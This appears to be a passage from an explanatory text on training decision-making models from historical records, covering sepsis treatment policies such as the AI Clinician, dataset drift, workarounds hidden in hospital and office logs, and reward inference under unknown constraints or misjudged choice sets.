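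In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) object to reinforcement learning from hospital records in general because they think such records are rarely free of hidden confounders.

Estimating how a new policy would have performed is also hard, because few patients received the treatment it recommends from start to finish. If each of a doctor's decisions has a 30% chance of matching the policy, ten in a row will match about six times in a million, so probably none of 17,083 patients would have a full match. An evaluation then has to rely on a few close matches or on a model's predictions. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* instead examined the treatments proposed for individual patients, since a policy with good average results can still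 recommend bad treatments.

Members of the original team later checked the AI Clinician for dangerous recommendations. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards, including leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated and giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician recommended 20,079 hazardous choices, and a version retrained with a 30-point penalty for each one still recommended 18,929.

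Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions may have been right. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill otherwise, so their doctors may have tolerated it deliberately. A patient with a brain injury may need high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues selected the data carefully to limit the effect of such missing context, but they acknowledge that some of the effect may remain.

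Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy at 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained version. On the original reward scale, 99.5 would mean that only one patient in 400 dies, and 0 would mean that half of them do. A death rate of one in 400 is implausibly low for sepsis in intensive care, so these values can't be taken as estimates of survival. They describe the original system as a proof of concept that was never meant to be used without changes.

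Tests with current patients have been small. In the first study, XP1, the team showed off-duty doctors batches of patient data to check the system's safety. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a second study, which would run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. The registry entry of the same name (2023) gives a target of 64 patients and a planned finish in June 2023, but lists the study's status as unknown. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still named the lack of randomised trials as a major barrier to using "AI clinicians".

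Requiring a doctor to approve each dose is only a partial safeguard. Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases and asked them to prescribe. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and adding a simple explanation made no substantial difference.

Sepsis alerts have had much larger trials. Scientific American reported that doctors and nurses at five Johns Hopkins sites used one called TREWS in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The 2022 results suggest earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. But an alert leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, so the results are little help in judging whether a learned treatment policy would work.

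### Sepsis care since 2012

Sepsis care has changed since doctors treated the patients in the AI Clinician's training data. Nguyen and colleagues describe several changes:

- Early guidelines drew heavily on a protocol with fixed targets for blood pressure and other measurements. Large trials in 2014 and 2015 found it no better than usual care, and later guidelines gave more weight to the doctor's judgement.
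- Since 2015, US hospitals have had to report whether they follow SEP-1, a set of required steps that includes a fixed volume of fluid for certain patients. This rule did not exist when doctors made the decisions in the log.
- Experts now favour adjusting fluids to the individual patient. In the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial of 2025, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients who responded to it, and started vasopressors early in patients with a particular blood-pressure pattern. Patients needed organ support for less time.

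Deployment conditions include new information as well as new rules. Festor and colleagues note that the closest thing to a measure of fluid volume in their data was central venous pressure, which they call a poor proxy. A policy trained on those records can't learn to use a better bedside test.

The AI Clinician tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor, and some doctors have since moved in a similar direction. But in a trial in emergency departments, mortality was similar whether patients received less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid. This result doesn't support the idea that the general shift saves many lives. It also doesn't rule out gains from tailoring doses to each patient, because benefits to some patients could have cancelled out harm to others.

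Researchers are still training sepsis policies on past records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method from the engine example, to choose steroid doses. They trained the policy on records from 3,070 patients and estimated its value at 1.94, compared with 1.84 for the doctors. The policy would have given steroids to fewer patients than the doctors did.

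These values are difficult to reconcile with the deaths in the data. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average from these rewards alone was about 0.23. One version of the reward added small daily bonuses for improvement, but these could add at most 1.05 over seven days. Unless the values are on a different scale, the evaluation overestimates the doctors' results, and it may overestimate the new policy's as well. The study also excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, so its data can't show how patients fare without them.

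In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) infer the goals of treatment from clinical notes, because the usual columns of a hospital record often miss things such as how a patient responded. A learner may recover some of what doctors knew from these notes, but only what they had time to write down.

### Drift in records and models

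A model's accuracy can change over the years even if the model stays the same. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) measured this in hospital records from 2008 to 2019 in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*. They trained separate models on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, then tested every model on all twelve years.

The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital replaced one system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, with another, ICD-10. The models' performance followed the same division, and the change of codes was associated with a decline. Fernández-Narro and colleagues had already merged the codes into broad categories to reduce this problem. The new system changed how staff recorded illnesses, so a model could get worse without any change in the patients or their treatment. (The database disguises admission dates, so the assigned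 years may be off by one.)

Changes in care can also make models less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies from 2015 to 2022 on sepsis prediction systems used in hospitals. The systems often performed worse after deployment than before, though the studies reported performance inconsistently.

Monitoring accuracy would catch these declines but could miss a mistake like the asthma rule. If a hospital ran the pneumonia model in the background, the model's predictions would remain accurate as long as doctors kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. The error would appear only once doctors began to follow the model.

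### Using differences between doctors

Old records may still be useful because doctors vary in how they treat similar patients. Nagendran and colleagues describe wide variation in sepsis care despite decades of research and international guidelines. If some of that variation comes from doctors' habits, the records are close to an experiment in which similar patients received different treatments.

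Suppose two doctors work alternate nights, and patients arrive regardless of who is on duty. One doctor gives a high dose of fluid to 20% of patients and the other to 80%. If 22% of patients die on the first doctor's nights and 25% on the second's, the estimated effect of the high dose is

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.22}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.05,$$

or five extra deaths per 100 patients whose dose depended on which doctor was working. Comparing nights avoids the problem that sicker patients may receive more fluid on any given night. But the doctors must not differ in other ways that affect survival, such as how quickly they give antibiotics. The AI Clinician compared doses within each recorded state, so it could not separate a doctor's habits from a doctor's reaction to something unrecorded.

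Treatment rules based on round numbers can provide a similar comparison. Patients with blood pressures of 79 and 81 are nearly alike, so if doctors give a drug only when blood pressure is below 80, a sudden difference in survival at 80 probably reflects the drug. This gives an estimate of the drug's effect on patients near the threshold, but it is much less informative about those far from it.

Neither comparison helps where all the doctors did the same thing. If they sent every asthmatic with pneumonia to intensive care, comparing doctors can't show what would have happened to those patients at home. Doctors did differ in the doses they gave for sepsis, but Nguyen and colleagues still regard most of what these algorithms produce as hypotheses. Old records can help researchers decide which of those doses to test in a trial.

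## Workarounds recorded as if they were policy

An ambulance dispatcher is supposed to send the nearest unit, unit 3, but sends unit 7 because unit 3's data terminal keeps losing messages. The log entry would look the same if the rule required sending unit 7. Hospital staff and office workers use similar workarounds many times a day, and a learner trained on their records can mistake the workarounds for the procedure.

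### What counts as a workaround

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) builds a general account of workarounds from about 300 articles. It defines a workaround as a deliberate change to how people work, meant to get past something they believe is keeping them from a goal. A workaround requires an existing procedure or practice, a goal, an apparent obstacle and somebody who can think of a way round it. People notice the obstacle, weigh the ways round it (including the risk of getting caught), and then choose one or drop the idea.

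Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, compared how 84 papers used the word and arrived at a narrower meaning. The action must be deliberate, the official route must be blocked, and the action must have the same goal as the official route. This version suits expert logs better, because it picks out cases where the goal stays the same and the obstacle may later go away.

Suppose a nurse has to scan a patient's wristband before giving a medicine, but the wristband is unreadable, so the nurse scans a spare copy of the barcode taped to the bed. That is a workaround. Some similar actions are not:

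- Error: the nurse scans the wrong patient's wristband by accident.
- Rule-breaking for private gain: the nurse scans the spare copy in order to take the medicine home. No official route leads to that goal.
- Authorised exception: the ward's instructions tell nurses to select the patient by hand when a wristband won't scan.
- Ordinary skill: the nurse starts with the patient who is in most pain, and the procedure leaves the order open.

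Alter counts actions taken for private gain as workarounds. One of his examples comes from two New England states in the 1980s, where payers switched from paying for services to paying by diagnosis. The share of strokes that doctors recorded under the more severe of two diagnoses then rose from 28% to 72%. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk would exclude deliberate upcoding like this. The distinction affects the remedy, because repairing a scanner removes the reason to scan a spare barcode but not the reason to steal medicine.

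Other cases are harder to classify. Some purchasing software could not issue an order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a supplier offered something for free. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk still call this a workaround if a manager approves it, because the software has the same fault. Alter leaves open when a repeated workaround becomes part of the routine. For someone using the log, the fault matters more than the manager's approval, because the five-dollar orders stop making sense once the software accepts zero.

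Sometimes people work around an obstacle that they only think exists. Alter describes staff who didn't know where to record credit card payments and put them in a field meant for a statistical code. This counts as a workaround, but only training will end it, not a repair.

Social workers under pressure to meet targets marked cases as complete while holding them for further review. They wanted to serve their clients well, which was the official goal, but they also wanted to look as if they had met the target. The practice was part workaround and part pretence, and either way the records listed unfinished cases as complete.

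### Barcode systems on hospital wards

Hospitals introduced barcode systems to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the wristband and the medicine, and the computer warns of any mismatch with the prescription. *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles, 2008) combined observation and interviews with the systems' records of overrides. According to Alter's summary, the study found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Nurses had attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, door frames and their belts. The causes included dead batteries, poor wireless reception and wristbands that patients had chewed.

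A later Dutch study measured how common such workarounds were. Under its protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their rounds in four hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed but thought the study was about the distribution system. After each round, the students compared their notes with the prescriptions to find errors and with the ward's written procedure to find workarounds.

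The students needed each ward's procedure because the same action could follow the rules in one hospital and break them in another. If a patient was asleep, one hospital's official rule was to leave the medicine at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning. Two other hospitals told nurses to record nothing and write a note. So even when every nurse followed the rules, an entry of "given" meant different things in different hospitals.

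*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations, or 62.7%. (The earlier results paper gives 66%.) The team had assumed 8% when planning the study. In 36% of the administrations with a workaround, the nurse scanned nothing, and in 28% the problem was with scanning the patient, for example because there was no wristband.

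*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) found that the odds of a medication error were 3.06 times as high when there was a workaround. If 5% of administrations without a workaround contained an error, about 14% of those with a workaround would.

It is less clear that the workarounds caused the errors. Most of the errors (78%) were omissions, where the patient didn't get a prescribed medicine. A nurse with too many patients may both skip scans and miss doses. In the 2020 analysis, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. The protocol's list of factors to adjust for included the ward, the day and the number of drugs, but not the number of patients per nurse. Some of the threefold difference may therefore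 come from short staffing.

The odds of a workaround were also 3.60 times as high in the evening as in the early morning. A clone trained on logs from these wards could learn both the workaround and a causal confusion, skipping the scan because it is evening. It would then keep skipping evening scans even if the hospital hired more evening nurses.

### Why good nurses do it

For *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) spent 91 shifts or part-shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals and interviewed many of the nurses. The fieldwork probably dates from the early 2010s, judging by its ethics reference numbers, so the software has likely changed since. The nurses saw workarounds both as a sign of expertise and as rule-breaking that could get them reprimanded. Some admired wards that strictly followed policy, but others pointed out that the nurses on one such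 ward often worked through their breaks and stayed late.

In some situations every option broke a rule or put someone at risk. The procedure required nurses to take the computer to the bedside to check the patient's identity, but wheeling it into an isolation room could spread a resistant infection. Many left it at the door and, to reduce the risk of a mix-up, wrote the patient's details on the medicine cup or had a colleague stand in the doorway and read the prescription aloud. When a prescription had expired and no doctor was available, nurses had to choose between giving the medicine without a valid order and withholding it.

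Several of the workarounds that Debono and colleagues saw would leave false entries in the record:

- Nurses signed for a medicine before giving it, so the recorded time was too early.
- Both nurses signed for a witnessed dose while preparing it, and then only one went to the patient.
- Nurses marked an overdue medicine as "delayed" to clear the warning from the screen.

At one hospital, that warning appeared next to the patient's name on the ward list, where colleagues could see it, and nurses felt it made them look lazy or unable to cope. At the other, it appeared only inside the patient's chart, and most nurses took it as a simple reminder. If the first hospital moved its warning into the chart, nurses would have less reason to mark medicines as delayed. A clone trained on the old entries would still mark medicines as delayed when they were an hour late, treating lateness as a reason for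 further delay.

Despite this evidence, it is hard to tell how much good or harm workarounds do overall. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), an earlier review of 58 studies, found that few had measured the effects.

### Forms that don't fit the facts

Software forms are a common source of workarounds outside hospitals too. In *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025) asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to enter records into three simple programs for exam grades, new employees and conference registrations. They didn't tell the participants what the study was about. Each participant received 45 records that did not fit the form, such as a grade of 105 where the maximum was 100, or three phone numbers for a single box.

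Participants skipped 22 of these 675 records and tried to enter the rest. Zaheri and colleagues counted 920 workarounds, since one record could involve several. Most often, participants changed the data to suit the form or used part of the form for something else, for example by ticking an unrelated box to mark a record as suspicious. They also explained the problem in a comment box or left out some of the data.

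In 245 records the participants combined methods, most often by changing the data and explaining the change in a comment. Those comments could help anyone who later trains a model on such records, but an engineer who keeps only the structured columns would keep the altered grade and lose the reason for it. The participants had no customers waiting, so they may have explained more than a busy clerk would.

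### How a placeholder becomes a rule

Alter mentions insurance call centres where operators enter dummy data because the software requires certain details before it will show a price. Suppose one of the required fields is annual mileage. Many callers don't know theirs, so the operator types 1,000. A colleague later gets the true figure and files it in a separate system.

1. The obstacle leaves no trace. The form refuses to continue without a number, but no row records the refusal.
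2. The workaround recurs. Agents learn it from one another, and after 10,000 calls there are 3,000 placeholders.
3. The placeholder looks like a regular decision. A clone trained to fill in the form learns to enter 1,000 whenever the caller hasn't given a mileage. It passes its tests, because the agents did the same in the held-out calls.
4. The company removes the obstacle. The field becomes optional and the correct action is to leave it blank, but the clone still types 1,000. The new software sets the price straight from that entry, so everyone who doesn't know their mileage gets a discount for hardly driving.

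The old records also mislead a model that predicts claims. Say 20% of customers really drive very little and 4% of them make a claim each year, compared with 9% of the rest, for an average of 8%. Of the 7,000 customers whose real mileage is on record, 1,400 drive very little. The 3,000 with a placeholder appear to do so too, but if they are a typical mix of customers, 8% of them make a claim. The combined claim rate of the two groups is

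$$\frac{1{,}400 \times 0.04 + 3{,}000 \times 0.08}{4{,}400} \approx 6.7\%,$$

so the model would overcharge the people who really do drive very little.

An engineer who suspects that 1,000 miles was entered as a placeholder can compare the claim rate of customers recorded at exactly 1,000 with that of customers at 900 and 1,100. A cluster of entries at 1,000 is weak evidence on its own, because callers also round their guesses. But if 8% of the customers at 1,000 make claims and only 4% of those at 900 and 1,100 do, most of the entries at 1,000 are probably placeholders.

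More generally, let $q$ be the share of logged cases in which the obstacle was present. A clone that can't tell when it was present learns a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = q\,\pi_E(a \mid s, \text{blocked}) + (1-q)\,\pi_E(a \mid s, \text{clear}).$$

If scanners failed 60% of the time and nurses skipped the scan only then, the clone will skip 60% of scans even after the hospital buys working scanners. If the scanners always failed, the log contains no examples of scanning. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning would then avoid scanning, the official procedure, much as it avoided the high setting at the cooling plant. The plant's operators obeyed their constraint, but the nurses worked around theirs, so their log contains many instances of an unauthorised action.

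People may also keep using a workaround after the obstacle is gone, as the plant's operators stayed on medium out of habit. Alter cites a factory where engineers added a temporary manual step because a new grinding machine didn't yet work with the rest of the line. The operators came to depend on the manual step and later stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never got the full benefit of the machine.

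An obstacle can also go away only in part. Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, describe a university project to let staff ask an AI model questions about a spending log. The log would grow by more than 35,000 rows a year, too many for the model to read at once, so Lee wrote a script that summarised it first. Lee and colleagues expected that a larger input limit alone would not make the script unnecessary, because models also tended to overlook information in the middle of long inputs.

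### Finding workarounds in event logs

Many organisations keep event logs, which list the steps of each case in order with their times. The standard way to look for departures is conformance checking, which compares each sequence of steps with a model of the prescribed process. Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, explain that it shows where a case departs from the model but treats all departures alike. For the barcode procedure, four cases might look like this:

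| What happened | Steps in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse follows the procedure | Wristband, medicine, signature | Match |
| The nurse scans a copy of the wristband taped to the door frame | Wristband, medicine, signature | Match |
| The wristband won't scan, so the nurse skips it | Medicine, signature | Deviation |
| The nurse follows the procedure, but the network loses a scan | Medicine, signature | Deviation |

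The comparison misses the workaround at the door frame and flags a nurse who did nothing wrong. No algorithm could distinguish these cases by the order of the steps alone, because the sequences are identical.

Timestamps can help reveal workarounds. If one nurse scans wristbands for six patients in twenty seconds, the wristbands are probably not on the patients. Keystrokes and mouse clicks, which software that records office work for training can capture, give further clues. Grohs and colleagues note that some methods for detecting workarounds are fully automatic and others only partly automatic. Zaheri and colleagues mention deep learning as one approach. For example, a network can learn how long each step usually takes and flag the cases that differ.

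A method that looks for unusual cases works best when workarounds are rare. On the Dutch wards, nearly two-thirds of medication administrations involved a workaround. A network trained on such records might treat workarounds as normal and flag the nurses who scanned everything.

When workarounds are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be false. Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases contain a workaround, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the other cases. It flags 400 cases with a workaround and 950 without one, so about 70% of its warnings are false. Someone who knows the work has to review the flagged cases, because deleting them all would remove mostly good data.

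### When the workaround is better than the procedure

An engineer who could detect every workaround in a log would still not know which rows to delete. Alter cites engineering analysts who knew that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid unless they entered the pipes as cold. A compliance check would remove the rows that reflect the experts' knowledge of this fault, and a learner trained only on the entries that followed the manual would get those pipes wrong.

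Organisations sometimes recognise a workaround and adopt it. Zaheri and colleagues give an example from Eclipse, a programming tool. One box accepts only whole numbers, so developers who wanted to enter "unlimited" typed −1, and this is now a documented feature. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* finds that workarounds can become official practice, or lead to fixes in the process or software that made them necessary, if the organisation has suitable ways of managing such changes.

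There is a strong case for keeping workarounds in the training data while the obstacle remains, because a clone that has only seen working scanners has nothing to copy when a battery dies. Once the obstacle is gone, keeping those rows causes errors. If the supplier corrects the pipe software, for example, a clone that copies the analysts by entering a hot pipe as cold will get a wrong answer.

Deleting rows can also change the sample in ways unrelated to the obstacle. On the Dutch wards, removing every administration with a workaround would leave a larger share from mornings and from shifts with enough nurses. The system would then have fewer training examples from crowded evenings, when the ward may need it most.

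It would be better to record each workaround with its reason. Some IT service desks already do this. Following widely used guidelines that Alter describes, they keep a database of known errors that lists each problem with its workaround. A learner with that information can use the workaround while the problem lasts and drop it afterwards. Few other workplaces keep such a record, so an engineer usually has to reconstruct the reasons from repair logs, software release notes and old rotas.

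### Judging a departure

Grohs and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding what to do about a departure once someone has found it. They drew it from 32 papers, interviews with six practitioners and a discussion with three researchers. Applied to a missing wristband scan, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Check for a logging error. Perhaps the nurse scanned the wristband and the network lost the record.
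2. Check whether the model of the process is wrong. In some of the Dutch hospitals, short-stay surgical patients don't wear wristbands, and staff attach them to the medicine cart instead.
3. Check for a justified exception that the model left out, such as an emergency.
4. Group the remaining cases with similar ones and judge their effect on the whole process, including risks that have not yet led to harm. The effect may be positive, neutral or negative.
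5. For positive and negative departures, decide whether acting on them is worth the effort.

The possible responses to a workaround are to filter out the case, ignore the workaround, prevent it in future or adopt it as the new procedure. Grohs and colleagues left the person's intentions out of the final judgement because people who mean well can't always foresee the consequences. A nurse who skips a scan to treat a patient's pain sooner may still give the wrong drug.

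The procedure is meant for managers improving a process that is still running. Someone training a model on an old log also has to check whether the obstacle still exists where the model will be used. Entering hot pipes as cold was a positive departure by any standard at the time, and a manager would have been right to adopt it, but it is no longer one once the supplier fixes the software.

An analyst can't answer most of these questions from the log alone. It doesn't contain the ward's written procedure, and a missing scan looks the same whether the cause was a lost signal, a chewed wristband or a nurse in a hurry. The effect of workarounds is also hard to judge, as the Dutch study shows, because short staffing may lead to both workarounds and errors.

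Asking the staff helps, but they may not give a full answer. The nurses in Debono and colleagues' study often lowered their voices when talking about workarounds, and some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers had routinely observed. An engineer asking the same questions for management may hear only the official procedure, so spending a few shifts on the ward is also worthwhile.

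## Constraint or preference: reading an expert's goals from choices

When a nurse skips a wristband scan, an engineer can ask whether the nurse couldn't scan it or chose not to. Inverse reinforcement learning must infer the answer from the choices alone, and a log has no rows for either the options people disliked or the ones they wanted but couldn't have.

### How a banned setting comes to look bad

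Suppose an observer has the cooling plant's log, with 953 days on medium and 47 on low, but doesn't know about the permit that forbade high. The noisy-choice model, the usual choice formula in inverse reinforcement learning, can multiply each benefit by a rationality parameter $\beta$, which measures how reliably the operators pick the better setting. With $\beta = 1$ and benefits of 2 for low and 5 for medium, operators who can use only those two settings choose medium 95.3% of the time, as in the log.

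With high also on offer and worth 9, the same operators would choose it on 98% of days, but the log has no such day. If the observer concludes that high's share is below one in a thousand, its benefit $h$ must satisfy

$$\frac{e^h}{e^2 + e^5 + e^h} < \frac{1}{1000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h < \ln\frac{e^2+e^5}{999} \approx -1.86.$$

Choices reveal only the differences between benefits, so the calculation fixes low and medium at their true values. The observer estimates the benefit of high as almost 7 below that of medium, when it is really 4 above. A less strict estimate barely helps, because a thousand days without high are still just compatible with an expert who chooses it on three days in a thousand, and allowing for that raises the upper limit on its benefit only to about −0.8. A plain maximum-likelihood fit does worse, because it lowers the benefit of high without end.

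An observer who knows the old menu leaves $e^h$ out of the denominator. From the same log, the observer then correctly estimates a gap of 3 between low and medium, and gets no estimate for high.

### The price of a limit

The mistake follows a general rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who maximise reward while keeping some cost $\psi(s,a)$ below a limit on average. They prove that such an expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert with the reward

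$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \xi\,\psi(s,a),$$

where $\xi \geq 0$ is the price of the limit. The price is zero if the limit doesn't affect the expert's choices.

The result requires strictly convex regularisation, a bonus for varied choices that leaves the expert with only one best policy. The entropy bonus behind the noisy-choice model is the usual example. Without a bonus, the constrained expert's policy is still optimal under the lowered reward, but other policies may be too.

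In the paper's example, one action is worth 0 and another is worth 2, and a limit lets the expert take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, the expert would take it 88% of the time. An observer who sees 75% and doesn't know about the limit infers that the gap in value is $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$, which is about 0.9 too small.

The plant's permit could have worked this way too, by limiting the share of days on high instead of forbidding it:

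| Limit on days at high | Apparent benefit of high | Price of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.05 | 3.95 |
| 10% | 2.85 | 6.15 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| 0.1% | −1.86 | 10.86 |

An outright ban lies beyond the end of the table. Under noisy choice, no finite price brings a setting's share to exactly zero.

The table suggests a way to use logs from more than one period to test whether operators avoided high because of a constraint or a preference. If they simply disliked high, its apparent benefit would stay the same when the permit changed. In the table, it falls from 2.85 to 0.45 when the limit tightens from 10% to 1%.

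How much the limit lowers the apparent benefit of high also depends on the other settings. Suppose a new filter raises the benefit of medium from 5 to 8 while the 10% limit stays in place. The operators would still use high on the full 10% of days, because it is still better than medium. An engineer who kept using the apparent benefit of 2.85 for high would predict it on only 0.6% of days. That figure of 2.85 fits the old behaviour perfectly, but it mixes the operators' goal with facts about the permit and the other settings.

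### When an inferred reward survives a change

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour go on to ask when an inferred reward will still give the right policy after conditions change. Their theorem covers all small changes in the dynamics together with any change in the limits, including their removal. Transfer to all of these changes is possible if and only if the observer has identified the expert's reward up to a constant, meaning any reward that fits the log differs from the true one by the same amount in every state and for every action. Economists have shown that transfer to some particular changes requires knowing less about the reward.

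The condition is hard to meet even for an expert who was free to choose anything. Suppose the operators could use high, but the old compressor broke down after one day in ten on high and needed a repair. Compare two accounts of what they wanted, leaving discounting aside:

- High is worth 9 and medium 5, and a repair has no value in itself.
- High is worth 4 and medium 5, and each repair is worth 50.

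Under the second account, a day on high brings 4 plus a one-in-ten chance of 50, which again averages 9. Both accounts predict the same choices on every day, so no amount of data from the old compressor can tell them apart. Once the owner installs a compressor that never breaks down, the best setting is high under the first account and medium under the second.

The general form of this trick is potential shaping. Choose any number $\eta(s)$ for each state and add

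$$\eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\eta(s')\big]$$

to the reward. Whatever the expert loses on entering a state comes back on leaving it, so the best policy stays the same. But the sum contains the transition probabilities $P$, and the amounts stop cancelling once $P$ changes. An active limit adds a further ambiguity. If the expert already uses high as often as the permit allows, raising its benefit from 9 to 90 changes nothing in the log.

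An observer can remove both ambiguities by restricting which rewards to consider. If no allowed reward can reproduce the effect of shaping or of a limit, only the true one remains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a check for this for rewards built from a fixed list of features, but it requires knowing the old dynamics and the old limits.

They tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells, with rewards on two of them and limits on how much time an agent could spend in two blocks of cells. The learners were given the expert's exact behaviour, so any loss was not due to a shortage of data. They differed in whether they were given the limits and in whether they could assign rewards to any cell or only to the 20 along the edge. The table gives the loss compared with the best policy, measured by a score that includes the bonus for varied choices.

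| Learner | Loss with the limits in force | Loss after lifting them |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, rewards on the edge only | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knows the limits, rewards anywhere | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards on the edge only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The last two rows are a reason for caution about choosing a model by how well it fits the log. The learner that could place rewards anywhere imitated the effect of the limits much more closely, so it did better while the limits lasted and worse once they were gone. The small loss in the second row also shows that failing the strict condition can do very little harm in practice, at least on a small grid and for a learner that knows the limits.

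### Five ways to misjudge the options

An observer can be wrong in several ways about which options a person was choosing between, and some of these errors do far more damage than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

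Freedman and colleagues sort the mistakes by whether the best option was really open to the person or exists only in the observer's list, and by whether that list omits real options, adds false ones, or does both. Five of the six combinations are possible, because a list that only omits options can't contain a false best option. The examples in the table come from the plant, where the operators' real options are low and medium. The last column gives the average harm in the experiment described below.

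| Class | Observer's mistake at the plant | Mean regret in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out low | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds boost, which wrecks the machine | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out low and adds boost | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds high | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out low and adds high | 2.059 |

The experiment used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, each with some lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person chose the best path from a limited set of paths. A robot with a mistaken idea of that set then inferred how much the person minded lava and extra steps, and planned its own route. Six random pairs of sets on each grid gave 24 cases per class. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so it can be negative if the mistake helps.

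The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to the robot's route. A minority of bad cases produced the averages. The worst regret was 24.7 in B3 and 1.6 in B2. If all 24 cases count equally, the worst B3 case alone accounts for half of the B3 average. The experiment is good evidence that B3 can go disastrously wrong, but little evidence of how often it does.

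The observer makes its worst errors when the person's choice is the worst of the options the observer thinks were available. In one example, the person had only two paths, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person had chosen that path over several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted to take a long path through lava.

After a ban is lifted, an observer who reads the old log as if the operators had today's options falls in class B2. Those options include everything the operators could do, plus the newly legal setting, which is the best one. If the newly legal setting had been boost, the same mistake would fall in class A2 and do no harm, because the observer would correctly conclude that boost is bad.

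B3 needs a change that both adds and removes options. Say the owner fits a new dial with medium and high but no low. Assume also that the observer expects each step up the dial to add the same amount to the benefit. With the real menu of low and medium, the log gives +3 per step. With high added, as in B2, the best fit is about −0.07, so the operators seem not to care how much cooling they get. With high added and low removed, medium becomes the weakest setting on the list and the operators seem always to have chosen it. The estimate drops below −6.9 per step, which is the opposite of the truth. (If the new dial had added only a feeble setting, medium would still be the best option. The mistake would then belong to A3, where the average regret was close to zero.)

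The 47 days on low should reveal the B3 mistake, because low is not on the observer's menu. Freedman and colleagues exclude such impossible choices from their classes for this reason and suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe policy when it sees one. But an engineer preparing an old log may well routinely delete the rows for discontinued settings, which would remove the only sign of the mistake.

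Limits on which options a person considers have the same effect as permits. In a fifth grid, the simulated person took "goal" to mean "end" and considered only paths that ended at the goal. All of these crossed lava, while a path that stopped elsewhere would have avoided it. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected that path, and had a regret of 0.67.

### Assuming too many options or too few

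An observer who can't find out the old menu has to risk assuming either too large a menu or too small a one. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large one, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The case for avoiding B3 is strong, but the case for A2 is weaker, since its average benefit of 0.04 is small beside a standard deviation of 0.49. They also prove that A1 and A2 cancel out if the person would choose the same thing from either of two menus and each menu is equally likely to be the real one. The loss from mistaking one menu for the other then equals the gain from the opposite mistake.

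Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the reverse. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee but can't avoid spilling at least three-quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup upright, it learns that they want to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when a person always picks the best available option, a robot that overestimates their options can become certain of the wrong reward. If it underestimates them, at worst it learns nothing. In the extreme case, the robot assumes the demonstration was the only option, which makes it the best choice under any reward.

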